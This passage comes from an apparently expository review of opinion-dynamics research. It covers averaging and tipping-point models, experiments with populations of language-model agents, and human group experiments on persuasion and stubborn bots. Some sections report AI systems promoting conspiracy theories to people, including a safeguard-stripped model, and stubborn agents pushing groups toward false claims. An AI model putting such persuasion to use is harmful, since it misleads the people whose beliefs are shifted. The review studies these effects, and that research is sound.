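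Tarantino and colleagues find that agents who make more effort can win over fewer people than agents who make less, but they still move the population in their own direction. As with Hegselmann's radicals, the average opinion does not necessarily decline along with the number of people won over.

Comparing the two kinds of agent matters more for testing. Anna and Ben started at 0.7 and 0.5 with a confidence limit of 0.21, and they lost contact when five persuaders at 0.9 pulled Anna away. If the same five start at 0.7, they are within both friends' confidence limit, and both friends move to 0.67 in the first round. Both then follow the persuaders to 0.8 and on to 0.9.

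An early test would miss this advantage. When opinions are spread evenly around 0.5, an agent at 0.5 raises some people's opinions and lowers others', so its first effect on the average is about zero. An agent at 1 has a clear positive effect immediately. A trial of single conversations would therefore rank the two in the wrong order, and the same error would occur with any persuader that starts close to people's current opinions.

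However, the simulated agents took more than 8,000 rounds to reach 1, or about 23 years at one round a day. Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge that the gradual approach needs much more time, and that an agent with a fixed opinion may be better when time is short.

Researchers can also use real data for just some of the inputs to a bounded-confidence model. *A Model for the Influence of Media on the Ideology of Content* (2019) includes media accounts that never change their ideology, and one part of the paper bases these accounts' follower numbers on data from real outlets.

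### What the recorded links add

The formula for the long-run shift includes λ and m but not who follows whom. As long as everyone has as much influence as they receive, a ring of neighbours and a network of 80,000 people shift by the same average amount. Using a recorded network changes the average mainly because influence in it is unequal. That inequality can matter a great deal for particular accounts, and it is one reason the number of bots in a network was such a poor guide to their estimated effect.

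But a follower link doesn't show that one person influences another. People tend to follow accounts they already agree with, so their opinions would resemble those of the accounts they follow even without any persuasion. Correlations of 0.43 or 0.78 are therefore weak evidence that removing an account would change its followers' minds. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that measuring the effect directly requires a large study of users on a real platform.

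The links in all these networks also stay fixed, so simulated users can't unfollow a bot. Unfollowing is probably the easiest way for a real person to avoid a stubborn agent's influence.

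## Experiments with populations of language models

In all the models so far, a researcher wrote the rule for how people respond to what they hear. Some recent experiments replace the modelled people with language models that read each other's messages. How these agents respond depends on their training and prompts, so researchers have to measure it. The results describe language models, and people may respond differently.

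### Measuring how a language model updates

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured the rule in eight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. An agent's opinion was its confidence, from 0 to 1, that a claim was true. The 45 claims included facts (octopuses have three hearts), popular myths (bats are blind) and open questions.

Each test was a short chat in which the model appeared to have already given a confidence of, say, 35%. The next message reported that another participant had said 80% and asked for an updated figure. Dhayalkar averaged all the possible two-digit answers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, to avoid the randomness of a single written answer.

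Each model went through 8,820 exchanges, one for every combination of seven starting opinions, seven peer opinions, four wordings of the peer's message and 45 claims. In another 315 tests per model, there was no peer, and the message only asked the model to reconsider. Across the eight models, this gives 73,080 measurements.

The weight an agent gives its peer is

weight = (new opinion − old opinion) / (peer's opinion − old opinion)

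An agent that moves from 0.35 to 0.53 after hearing a peer's opinion of 0.80 has given that peer a weight of 0.4. If it drops to 0.30 instead, the weight is about −0.1, which can't happen in an averaging model. Among exchanges where the two opinions were at least 0.3 apart, the share of negative weights ranged from 5% in Mistral 7B to 24% in Gemma 2 9B.

Dhayalkar calls this repulsion, which is a stronger claim than the numbers support, because the models also changed their answers when told nothing. Suppose an agent at 0.35 would fall to 0.20 if asked to reconsider, but falls only to 0.30 after hearing a peer at 0.80. Its weight is negative even though hearing the peer left it 0.10 higher than it would otherwise have been.

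In Llama 3.1 8B, 41% of updates ended outside the range between the two opinions, but the figure fell to 4% when Dhayalkar excluded updates that the model's drift without a peer could explain. In the smallest Qwen model, it fell from 68% to 38%. Much of what looks like a reaction to the peer is therefore probably the model drifting on its own. Some updates still break the averaging rule, and the proof that a persuader at the end of the scale can't backfire doesn't cover them.

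### Small drifts that add up

If two agents give each other equal weight, their average opinion stays the same after they talk. With Qwen2.5 1.5B agents, the average rose by about 0.10 per exchange. The rise was almost identical for true and false claims, so it was not a response to evidence.

Much smaller drifts can add up to a large change in a group's average opinion. If the average rises by 0.02 every round, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 30 rounds, and one that starts at 0.5 reaches it after 20. The starting point then affects only how long the change takes. In practice, the drift changes as opinions change, and a group in agreement stops drifting only at an opinion that its members keep when they hear it from each other.

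Dhayalkar checked the measured rule against groups of 12 real agents that talked for eight rounds, with 80 groups per model. Two predictors were run on the same sequence of encounters. The first was the fitted rule, which interpolates between the measured exchanges, and the second was plain averaging with half the weight on the peer. When predicting one round ahead, plain averaging made errors between 1.3 and 4 times as large as the fitted rule's. It did worse at predicting where groups ended up. For example, groups of Qwen2.5 3B agents talked themselves out of a false claim, but averaging predicted that they would stay near their starting opinion.

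Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents finished with an average confidence of 0.14 in the false claims, while groups of Gemma 3 4B agents finished with 0.79. Changing which agents were connected to each other altered a model's result by at most 0.11.

Gemma 3 4B's average change in opinion over single exchanges did not predict what its groups would come to believe. In single exchanges, its confidence in false claims fell slightly, by 0.015 on average, yet its groups ended up believing them. The same happened with Qwen2.5 7B. The likely reason is that the average covers 15 myths and every combination of opinions, while the groups discussed two myths and spent most of their time at a few opinions.

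Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents using the fitted rule instead of the language models themselves, which would have needed about 500 million updates per model. Over 30 rounds, simulated populations of four of the eight models usually became confident in the false claims. The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average. This is weaker evidence against the older theory than the paper's title suggests, because connections also don't affect the final average in an averaging model with balanced influence.

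### The same number in different words

The peer's message always gave a number, but the peer either stated it plainly, claimed to be certain, admitted to guessing, or used a longer, neutral wording. In the simulations, Dhayalkar changed only this wording and kept the network, the starting opinions and the order of encounters the same.

| Model | Final average, plain wording | "Certain" peer | Unsure peer | Average gap between highest and lowest of the four wordings |
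|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

In one case with Qwen2.5 3B, wording alone moved the final average by 0.85. Dhayalkar reports that even framing effects too small to detect statistically in single exchanges grew into large differences over 30 rounds.

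Compounding is one explanation. Another is that a wording might raise confidence in some claims and lower it in others. These effects would cancel out in an average over 45 claims, but not in a population discussing a single claim. Either way, two wordings could appear equally persuasive in a test of single exchanges but lead a population to quite different beliefs.

### Ten per cent stubborn agents

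Dhayalkar also fixed up to 10% of the simulated agents at 0.95 confidence that the claim was true, whether or not it was. This moved the final average by at most 0.15. Under plain averaging, the same stubborn agents would have moved everyone else's confidence from 0.5 to about 0.85 in the 30 rounds. Some populations were already close to 0.95 and could not have moved much closer, but others were well below it.

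The stubborn agents had a much larger effect on agreement. Dhayalkar counted a run as reaching consensus if the final standard deviation of opinions was below 0.12.

| Model | Runs ending in consensus, no stubborn agents | With 10% stubborn agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |
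| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |

Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a population of language models instead of winning it over. The measure may exaggerate the fragmentation. If the standard deviation includes the stubborn agents themselves, a population with 10% of its members at 0.95 and the rest at exactly 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.135, so it fails the consensus test even though 90% of its members agree completely. This would explain why Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, whose populations ended up relatively close to 0.95, lost the least consensus. It probably doesn't explain everything, since Llama's populations never reached consensus even on the true claim, where their confidence was already high.

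All eight models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Dhayalkar acknowledges that the findings may not extend to much larger models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Groups in which one stubborn agent prevails

Other experiments from 2026 suggest the opposite. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) had groups of four to eight agents answer multiple-choice questions over ten rounds. They used six language models, most of them much larger, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which agents stay attached to their starting opinions, accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated probabilities. When fitted to data through round seven and run forward, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds.

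A single stubborn agent with a wrong answer could also sway others. In fully connected groups of six, about a third of the other agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one on questions they had all answered correctly without the stubborn agent.

The results conflict partly because the researchers measure fit differently. Abedini and colleagues measure it on the opinions themselves, which usually settle in fewer than ten rounds in their experiments, so predicting no further change would also do well in the last three rounds. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, measure it on the changes from one round to the next, which is a harder test. They had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. A Friedkin-Johnsen model fitted to some runs accounted for only 4% to 12% of the changes in a new run.

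Model size alone doesn't explain the conflict. In Pokharel and Dantu's experiment, Llama 3.1 70B agents' confidence in the correct diagnosis went more than 0.10 outside the range of the group's starting values in 77% of runs, compared with about 25% for two smaller models, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. In both DeGroot's model and Friedkin and Johnsen's, confidence can't leave that range.

Pokharel and Dantu then added a hidden fixed opinion, called an anchor, that pulls on each agent. This raised the share of changes explained in new Llama runs to 44%, but made the predictions for gpt-oss-20b much worse. With only ten diseases and three agents per group, the study is too small to establish which kinds of model behave like Llama, but it does show that departures from averaging are not limited to models below 9 billion parameters.

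The tasks also differ. Dhayalkar's peers send only a number, while the stubborn agent of Abedini and colleagues gives reasons and rebuts objections, and in a fully connected group every other agent hears it each round. Prompts can also produce part of the result. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports dialogues largely consistent with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except in Mistral Large, but the prompt had invited the agents in those dialogues to consider their initial beliefs. Agents without that information followed DeGroot's model almost perfectly.

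### The bias that agents already share

Arguments alone don't make the Friedkin-Johnsen model fit. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had groups of 30 agents write posts to each other about climate change, vaccines and gun control. The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicted new runs no better than DeGroot's, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned opinions. A different addition helped far more:

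x(next) = λ × (starting opinion) + c × b + (the remaining weight) × (average of own and neighbours' opinions)

Here b is a single opinion towards which all the agents drift, whatever their initial opinions, and c is the strength of that pull. Including the pull cut the error in the predicted average by up to 88%. The fitted c was between 0.17 and 0.37, while λ never exceeded 0.04. The value of b depends on the model and the topic. Probine and colleagues don't separate the effect of training on b from the effects of the prompts or their method of scoring posts.

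In the equation, the shared bias b acts exactly like a stubborn agent that everyone hears in every round, so any stubborn agent added to the population has to compete with it. A population with the values fitted to Qwen3 on gun control settles at 0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1, ignoring a small tendency to favour like-minded neighbours. If 10% of everyone's neighbours were stubborn at −1, the other agents would settle at about 0.61, whereas without the shared bias they would all settle at −1.

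This could explain much of the disagreement about stubborn agents. The myth about bats probably appears many times in the models' training data and gives them a strong bias one way, so a stubborn minority moves them little. Their bias may be much weaker when they choose among five plausible answers to a commonsense question. No experiment here varies only the strength of the bias, so this remains a conjecture. But it is a reason to measure a model's bias on a topic before concluding how easily a stubborn agent can move a group of its copies.

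### A tipping point that outlasts the persuader

Stubborn agents can also have a permanent effect. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. At each step, one agent sees a list of what all the others support and picks a side. It has no memory, even of its own last choice. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of picking the first opinion nearly always followed the same S-shaped curve:

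P = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The group's lean, m, runs from −1 when everyone supports the second opinion to 1 when everyone supports the first. The model's own bias on the topic is h, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. With β at 2 and no bias, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the larger side 69% of the time, compared with 60% in the voter model.

If β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, a large majority for either opinion sustains itself, because majorities attract more than their share. This is true even of the opinion that the same agents would reject if they started evenly split. De Marzo and colleagues found that either majority could sustain itself for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

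Now add stubborn supporters of the first opinion. Let z be their number divided by the number of ordinary agents, and M the lean of the whole group, stubborn agents included. The group settles where

M = tanh[β(M + h)] + z(1 − M)

For small z, this equation has a stable solution with most ordinary agents opposed and another with most in favour, separated by an unstable one. As z grows, the opposed solution and the unstable one approach each other. They merge and disappear at

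z = β / cosh²[β(M + h)] − 1

With β at 2 and h at 0, solving the two equations together puts the tipping point at a z of about 0.19. A group of 50 that starts out opposed then behaves like this:

| Stubborn supporters | Ordinary agents in favour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 9 | 13% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 0 again, after the ten have left | 98% |

The equations ignore chance, which could tip a real group of 50 somewhat earlier. In a Friedkin-Johnsen model, everyone's opinions drift back once the AI is removed, but here the ordinary agents keep each other at the new position. A researcher who compared the population before the AI arrived and long after it left would still find the whole effect.

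De Marzo and colleagues observed both lasting and temporary changes of opinion in groups of Gemma agents. On a question about gender, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the change lasted after they left. On energy, 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present, because Gemma's bias towards renewables was too strong. Across models and topics, the observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones.

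These predictions came from individual agents' responses to different group splits. Tests on individuals can therefore predict how a population behaves, provided they vary what the individual believes everyone else thinks. The conditions were unusually favourable for prediction because every agent saw the whole group and had almost no other information, which probably also exaggerates conformity. Changing the prompt's introductory wording did not change the curve's shape, but it could move a topic across the threshold.

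Agents that know their own previous answer still show an S-shaped response to the share of peers who disagree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini changed its answer when only a minority did.

The threshold also depends on the direction of the change. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which agents try to choose the same word as their partner. In populations of a DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the population could move everyone from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For some pairs of words, no share was enough. Describing a population as having one fixed tipping threshold is therefore misleading.

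In this kind of game, a group can go against its members' preferences without any stubborn agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the words "straight" and "gay" individually preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". This resembles a sign reversal, although there is no persuader. The individual preference is an agent's choice before it has any memory of the game, so it can't be used to tell how the agent will respond to its partners' choices.

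### Direct and relayed influence

A population shift can include spillover, but the experiments so far don't distinguish between what agents hear from a persuader and what other agents pass on. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes a simulator that logs both. The researchers placed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models in five small networks taken from Twitter, with 18 to 42 agents each. In each run, either one agent argued for a policy throughout or two argued on opposite sides. The other agents could take actions such as posting, commenting and reposting, and the researchers measured their opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 after each of ten rounds. They did 4,400 runs on 55 policies.

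For each agent and round, the researchers counted the persuaders' posts that the agent saw directly and those that reached it through another agent that already leaned toward the persuaders' position. They used regression to estimate how much the agent's opinion changed for each additional post of either kind.

With two persuaders, direct posts had the expected association in all four models. Over a whole run, an agent saw about 50 direct posts from each side. Those in favour were associated with a total rise of 0.16 to 0.26, and those against with a total fall of 0.22 to 0.32. Relayed posts against the policy were associated with a further total fall of 0.015 to 0.053. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the association for one of these relayed posts was about as strong as for a direct one. Relayed posts in favour had a clear positive association in only two of the four models.

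With a single persuader, the number of posts an agent saw, directly or through relays, hardly predicted how much its opinion moved, even though most agents in four of the five networks moved towards the persuader. Perhaps the first few one-sided posts cause most of the movement. The design may also hide an effect of seeing more posts, because the researchers set each agent's starting opinion by its closeness to the persuader in the network. The agents likely to see the most posts therefore began with the least room to move. The estimates are associations, since the researchers did not randomise which posts each agent saw.

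The final opinions are consistent with a shared bias. A single persuader generally pulled agents away from the opinion their model gave with no context, while two opposed persuaders left them close to it.

In the densest network, only 22% to 52% of agents moved noticeably towards a lone persuader, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser networks. With two persuaders, a larger share moved towards the one in favour in the densest network than in the sparser ones. These results seem to contradict Dhayalkar's finding that the network hardly matters. But only one of the networks was dense, and the network also determined the agents' starting opinions, so the connections themselves may not explain the differences.

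The agents rarely said that they had changed their minds. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal and about 12% stated a softening, but the measurements after each round showed far more movement. A researcher who relied only on the other agents' messages would have missed most of the persuaders' effect.

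## Experiments with groups of people

A laptop can simulate ten thousand agents, but researchers have to recruit and pay human participants, so experiments in which people influence each other are small, usually with two to thirty people in a group. Few of these experiments involve AI, but they are still the most direct way to find out whether tests on individuals predict what a group does.

### From one voter to another

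*Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) tested whether persuasion spreads in the smallest group where it can, a group of two. Canvassers visited homes with two registered voters and gave whoever opened the door either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, an appeal to recycle. Nickerson then compared turnout between the two sets of homes among the residents who had not come to the door. In both experiments, 60% of the effect on the person who answered passed to the other resident.

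If an appeal raises turnout by 10 points among those who hear it, turnout among the people they live with rises by 6. The average across both groups rises by 8 points, instead of the 5 it would rise if the appeal affected only those who heard it. A study of only the people who answered the door would measure the 10-point effect correctly but miss the 6-point effect on the people they live with.

Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2017) point out in *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families* that the other resident of a canvassed home may have heard the canvasser too. They instead sent text messages to young Danes before two elections, because other people in the home are unlikely to see a text. About 30% of the effect seemed to reach others in the household, but the effects were too small for the researchers to be certain of any spillover. They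 found no sign of spillover to parents who lived elsewhere. Sinclair and colleagues (2012), who used letters, found spillover within households slightly over half the size of Nickerson's and none between neighbours.

These figures are for turnout, and I wouldn't apply them to opinions, because someone can go along with another person to vote without changing their mind about anything. About 60% of the Danish voters surveyed by Bhatti and colleagues had gone to the polling station with another voter, usually a family member they lived with.

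If every persuader's effect spread at the same rate, spillover would increase each one's effect on the population but leave their ranking unchanged. The ranking can change only if people pass on some messages more readily than others.

### What people are willing to repeat

Costello and colleagues asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue either for it or against it. In the first of four studies, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between these two effects was not statistically significant.

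In the fourth study, 1,272 people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Three of the four models usually did as they were told:

| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory (points) | Belief after arguing against it (points) | People who would share a post supporting the theory, after the AI argued for it (percentage points) |
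|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | +4.1 |

None of the increases in the last column was statistically significant. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them. Across all four models, arguing against a theory cut the share of people who would post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2.

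Claude and Grok changed beliefs at least as much when promoting a theory as when debunking it, but debunking affected posts much more. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Debunking made people less inclined to spread a theory even when it hadn't lowered their belief in it.

A rough calculation shows how equal effects on belief can then produce unequal population shifts. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 talk to a chatbot that moves each of them by 12 points, either towards a theory or away from it. Suppose also that each post changes its readers' beliefs by 20 points in total, for example by one point for each of 20 readers. The calculation takes the changes in posting from the study and uses Claude's figures for promotion, which include a 5.5-point fall in posts against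 the theory.

| | Promoting the theory | Debunking it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change among 100 users | 1,200 points | 1,200 points |
| Posts gained for the AI's side or lost by the other side | 14 | 46 |
| Change among readers | 280 points | 920 points |
| Average change across the town | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |

If the promoting chatbot moved its users by 15 points instead of 12, it would score higher in a test on individuals, but its population shift would be 1.8 points, still below 2.1. This rank reversal would not require bounded confidence or a tipping point.

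The experiment did not measure how posts affect readers, so that effect is assumed. Participants only said what they would share, and nobody read their posts, because Costello and colleagues did not want to spread conspiracy theories. The asymmetry may also be specific to conspiracy theories on public platforms. Someone who would never post that the moon landing was faked might still say so to his brother. On an ordinary policy question, where neither side is embarrassing, persuasion could spread equally well in both directions.

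### A minority of one in four

Repeated encounters can have a larger effect than a single encounter would reveal. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added stubborn agents, confederates who always used a different name.

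In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the attempt to change the name succeeded only in the group with more confederates.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people use the name that would have earned them the most with their recent partners. Suppose Anna remembers her last 12 partners and uses the name most of them used, choosing at random if there is a tie. One meeting with a confederate won't change her choice if all her other partners used the old name. If nobody else has switched, she has about a 1% chance of using the new name in any round when 20% of the people she meets are confederates, and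 about a 3% chance when 25% are.

Anna rarely uses the new name in either case, which looks like failure, but each time she does, other people remember it and become slightly more likely to use it themselves. With 20% confederates, this feedback stops when about 2% of ordinary members are using the new name. With 25%, each rise in use leads to another until nearly everybody has switched.

Individual behaviour predicts the group result here, provided the researcher knows how people respond to every mixture of partners. Centola and colleagues' model correctly predicted 80% of participants' choices. A before-and-after test of one encounter could not predict the group result, because it would find zero effect both for a minority that fails and for one that takes over.

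Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to apply everywhere. In their model, it falls if people have shorter memories and rises if they are attached to the old convention. The experiment paid people to agree on a name for a stranger's face, and no one has a principled reason to prefer one name over another. I expect opinions about abortion to be much harder to tip.

### Stubborn bots in a voting game

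Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019), in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, studied a voting game with 24 players assigned to two parties of 12. For four minutes, players could change how they intended to vote while watching a poll of a few other players. If more than 60% of players voted for one party in the end, its members received 2 units each and the other party's members 0.5. Otherwise the game ended in deadlock and nobody received anything. Players therefore wanted their own party to win but preferred losing to deadlock.

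The researchers used games with balanced polls and no bots to estimate how likely players were to back their own party when their poll predicted a win, a loss or a deadlock, early or late in the game. They then used these probabilities to predict the results of four other conditions, each with at least 20 games. The bots always announced a vote for their own party.

| Condition | Average vote share, predicted / observed | Games that a party won, predicted / observed |
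|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls, no bots (used to fit the model) | 50% / 48% | 63% / 55% |
| Network favours one party, no bots | 60% / 57% | 47% / 45% |
| Six bots placed to favour one party | 56% / 53% | 19% / 18% |
| Both parties mostly see their own side, no bots | 50% / 51% | 18% / 15% |
| Bots on both sides | 50% / 50% | 1% / 0% |

In the three conditions without a favoured party, the vote share is for whichever party had the colour yellow.

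These predictions, which are based on individual behaviour, are good. But, as in the naming game, the researchers measured how people responded to a range of social situations. Telling one player about one bot's vote and recording the change would not have been enough. The second row shows the same thing without any bots. Every player was visible to the same number of others, yet arranging who saw whom gave one party 57% of the vote.

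With bots on both sides, the average vote was the same as with no bots, so the population shift was about zero. But every game ended in deadlock, compared with just under half of games without bots. In the voter model, too, stubborn agents on both sides make large majorities rarer without moving the average.

The one-sided bots raised their party's share of the vote but may have reduced its chance of winning. Without bots, each party won about a quarter of the games. With the six bots, the two parties together won only 18%, so the favoured party can't have won more than that. There were fewer winners partly because a side needed 15 of the 24 votes, and if six players never switch sides, their opponents need 15 of the remaining 18. With so few games, though, the fall in the favoured party's own wins could be due to chance.

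### People and AI agents describing a shape

The bots in that game followed a fixed script. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead mixed people with agents run by a language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Each group had 24 members, who met in random pairs for 40 rounds. Each round, both partners saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces, and wrote a sentence describing it. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. People earned more for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were.

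Agreement is the average similarity between all pairs of descriptions in the last round, as measured by another language model. It did not rise or fall steadily with the number of agents:

| AI agents in the group | Agreement | Change from the all-human group | Estimate from mixing two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | | 0.70 |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | +8.0% | 0.61 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | −23.1% | 0.55 |
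| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | −14.5% | 0.57 |
| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | +4.3% | 0.69 |

Chen and colleagues argue that such changes are hard to predict by studying single exchanges between a person and an agent. But they did not test such a prediction, and much of the pattern has a simple explanation. The last column assumes that agreement is always 0.695 between two people, as in the all-human group, 0.95 between two agents, and 0.33 between a person and an agent. I chose the last two figures to fit the results, so the close match in the bottom three rows is not strong evidence. It does show that agreement could fall and recover merely because a group with 8 or 12 agents has many mixed pairs, while a group with 18 has many pairs of like-minded agents.

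The same assumptions fail badly for the group with three agents, where agreement rose instead of falling. The agents in that group seem to have adapted to the people. They moved further towards the people's initial style than the people moved towards theirs, although with only three agents the difference was not statistically significant. In all the groups with more agents, the people moved further than the agents did.

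The two groups with the strongest agreement settled on different kinds of description. The group with three agents described the tangram as something like a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 listed triangles and squares. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a description relied on comparison with something in the real world, the average was 0.80 in the group with three agents and 0.05 in the group with 18. People in the group with 18 agents were also less happy with the final description, even though they had come to use it. These two outcomes would look nearly the same on a measure of agreement alone.

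Chen and colleagues then kept the number of agents at eight but changed how stubborn they were. Telling the agents to stick to their own wording reduced agreement by a further 9.6%. It also raised the ratio of their influence over ideas to their influence over wording in the final descriptions, from 0.60 to 1.30. Telling them to copy their partners had no clear effect on agreement and cut the ratio to 0.34. The more stubborn agents therefore gained influence over content but made it harder for the group to agree. The ratio can also rise because influence over wording falls, so it doesn't measure how much the agents' total influence grew.

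Replacing the agents with a smaller model, which was less consistent from round to round, brought agreement back up to 0.73. The more capable model was therefore more disruptive at this share.

People also said they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. This reluctance seemed to reverse in the group with 18 agents, but that group had only six people.

The sample is smaller than it looks, which is a serious problem. Each condition had only one group, and every group described the same tangram. The 24 members of a group influenced one another, so they don't count as 24 independent observations, and the very small p-values mostly show that these particular groups differed. If somebody in the all-human group had thought of a catchier description in round two, the baseline might have been higher and the 8% gain might have disappeared. I would want perhaps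 ten groups at each share before relying on the order of the results.

The game is also very different from politics. The agents were not trying to persuade anyone, and people had no earlier views about the tangram to defend. People also earned money by agreeing, whereas someone who agrees with the other side in a political argument can lose friends.

### Other mixed groups

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a more substantive question, whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Participants occupied 25 positions on a grid, with a new participant in each position for each of eight rounds. They read the statements at neighbouring positions, chose the one they thought the group would be most likely to agree with, and rewrote it.

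The final variance was 0.45 among people alone and 0.20 in a network that was half people and half Grok agents, with supporting statements counted as 1, neutral ones as 0 and opposing ones as −1. Opposing statements disappeared from the mixed network. But Gaubert and colleagues ran each of these networks only once. They ran the all-AI network 21 times, and the uncertainty they report for its average implies that single runs differed by around 0.3, so the gap of 0.25 between the other two networks could easily be due to chance. Participants were also predicting what others would accept rather than giving their own opinions, so even a reliable difference might not mean that anyone had been persuaded.

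Experiments can include more groups when each group is small. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 138 groups of three and found that an AI facilitator without access to the right answer raised the share of groups that agreed on it from 33% to 57%.

### No reversal so far

No experiment with people has yet shown a persuasive AI causing a sign reversal or a rank reversal between individuals and a population.

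Costello and colleagues come closest to showing a rank reversal, but their experiment had no readers, so it can't show whether debunking or promotion would have shifted a population more. Stewart and colleagues' one-sided bots may have won votes while losing games, but that would be a conflict between two group outcomes, and the bots were scripts that made no arguments.

These experiments found no reversal, but that is weak evidence that reversals are rare. Finding one requires measuring the same persuaders on both individuals and whole groups, and none of the experiments did that with an AI trying to change people's opinions.

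## Whether simulated populations predict real ones

Until researchers measure the same persuasive AI on both individuals and whole groups, any estimate of its population shift has to come from a model. That estimate can be wrong because people don't follow the model's update rule, because the researcher put the wrong numbers into the rule, or because the world changes while the model assumes it stays the same.

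### How well averaging describes people

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has the best record in experiments with people. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's remark that it is the only framework tested in a consistent series of experiments on human subjects. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes one such experiment, with 30 groups of four people and 15 issues. For each issue, participants judged how confident someone should be before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one with a low payoff. They also distributed chips to show how much weight they had given themselves and each of the others.

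Using the chips to measure attention shares separately makes the test much harder to pass, because a group of four has 12 free shares, which could otherwise be adjusted to fit almost any set of final opinions. But questions about hypothetical risks probably don't touch anyone's politics, and four people in a laboratory can't consult friends outside the group.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model does less well outside the laboratory. Pokharel and Dantu describe OpinioNet, a 2026 model of ideological communities that also accounts for outside events. It outperformed the Friedkin-Johnsen model and two bounded-confidence models on opinion data from real social media. This suggests that the averaging rule leaves out something important, though it doesn't show that the rule is wrong, because a model with more inputs has an advantage.

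### Moving away from disliked views

In averaging models, an AI at one end of the opinion scale can backfire only if some people move away from what they hear. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) looked for this reaction in two laboratory studies, reported in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*.

In the first, 89 sociology students gave their opinions on 31 issues on a scale from 0 to 100. Each student then saw another person's opinion on one issue and gave their own again, repeating this seven to nine times with new people and issues. The more they disagreed, the further they moved towards the other person. If d is the initial distance, the fitted curve is

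shift towards the other person = −4.35 + 0.34d − 0.0009d²

On average, someone 20 points away moved about 2 points closer, someone 50 points away moved 10, and someone 80 points away moved 17. The negative value at zero distance could reflect repulsion, but random changes would also produce one, because a person who agrees completely can only move away.

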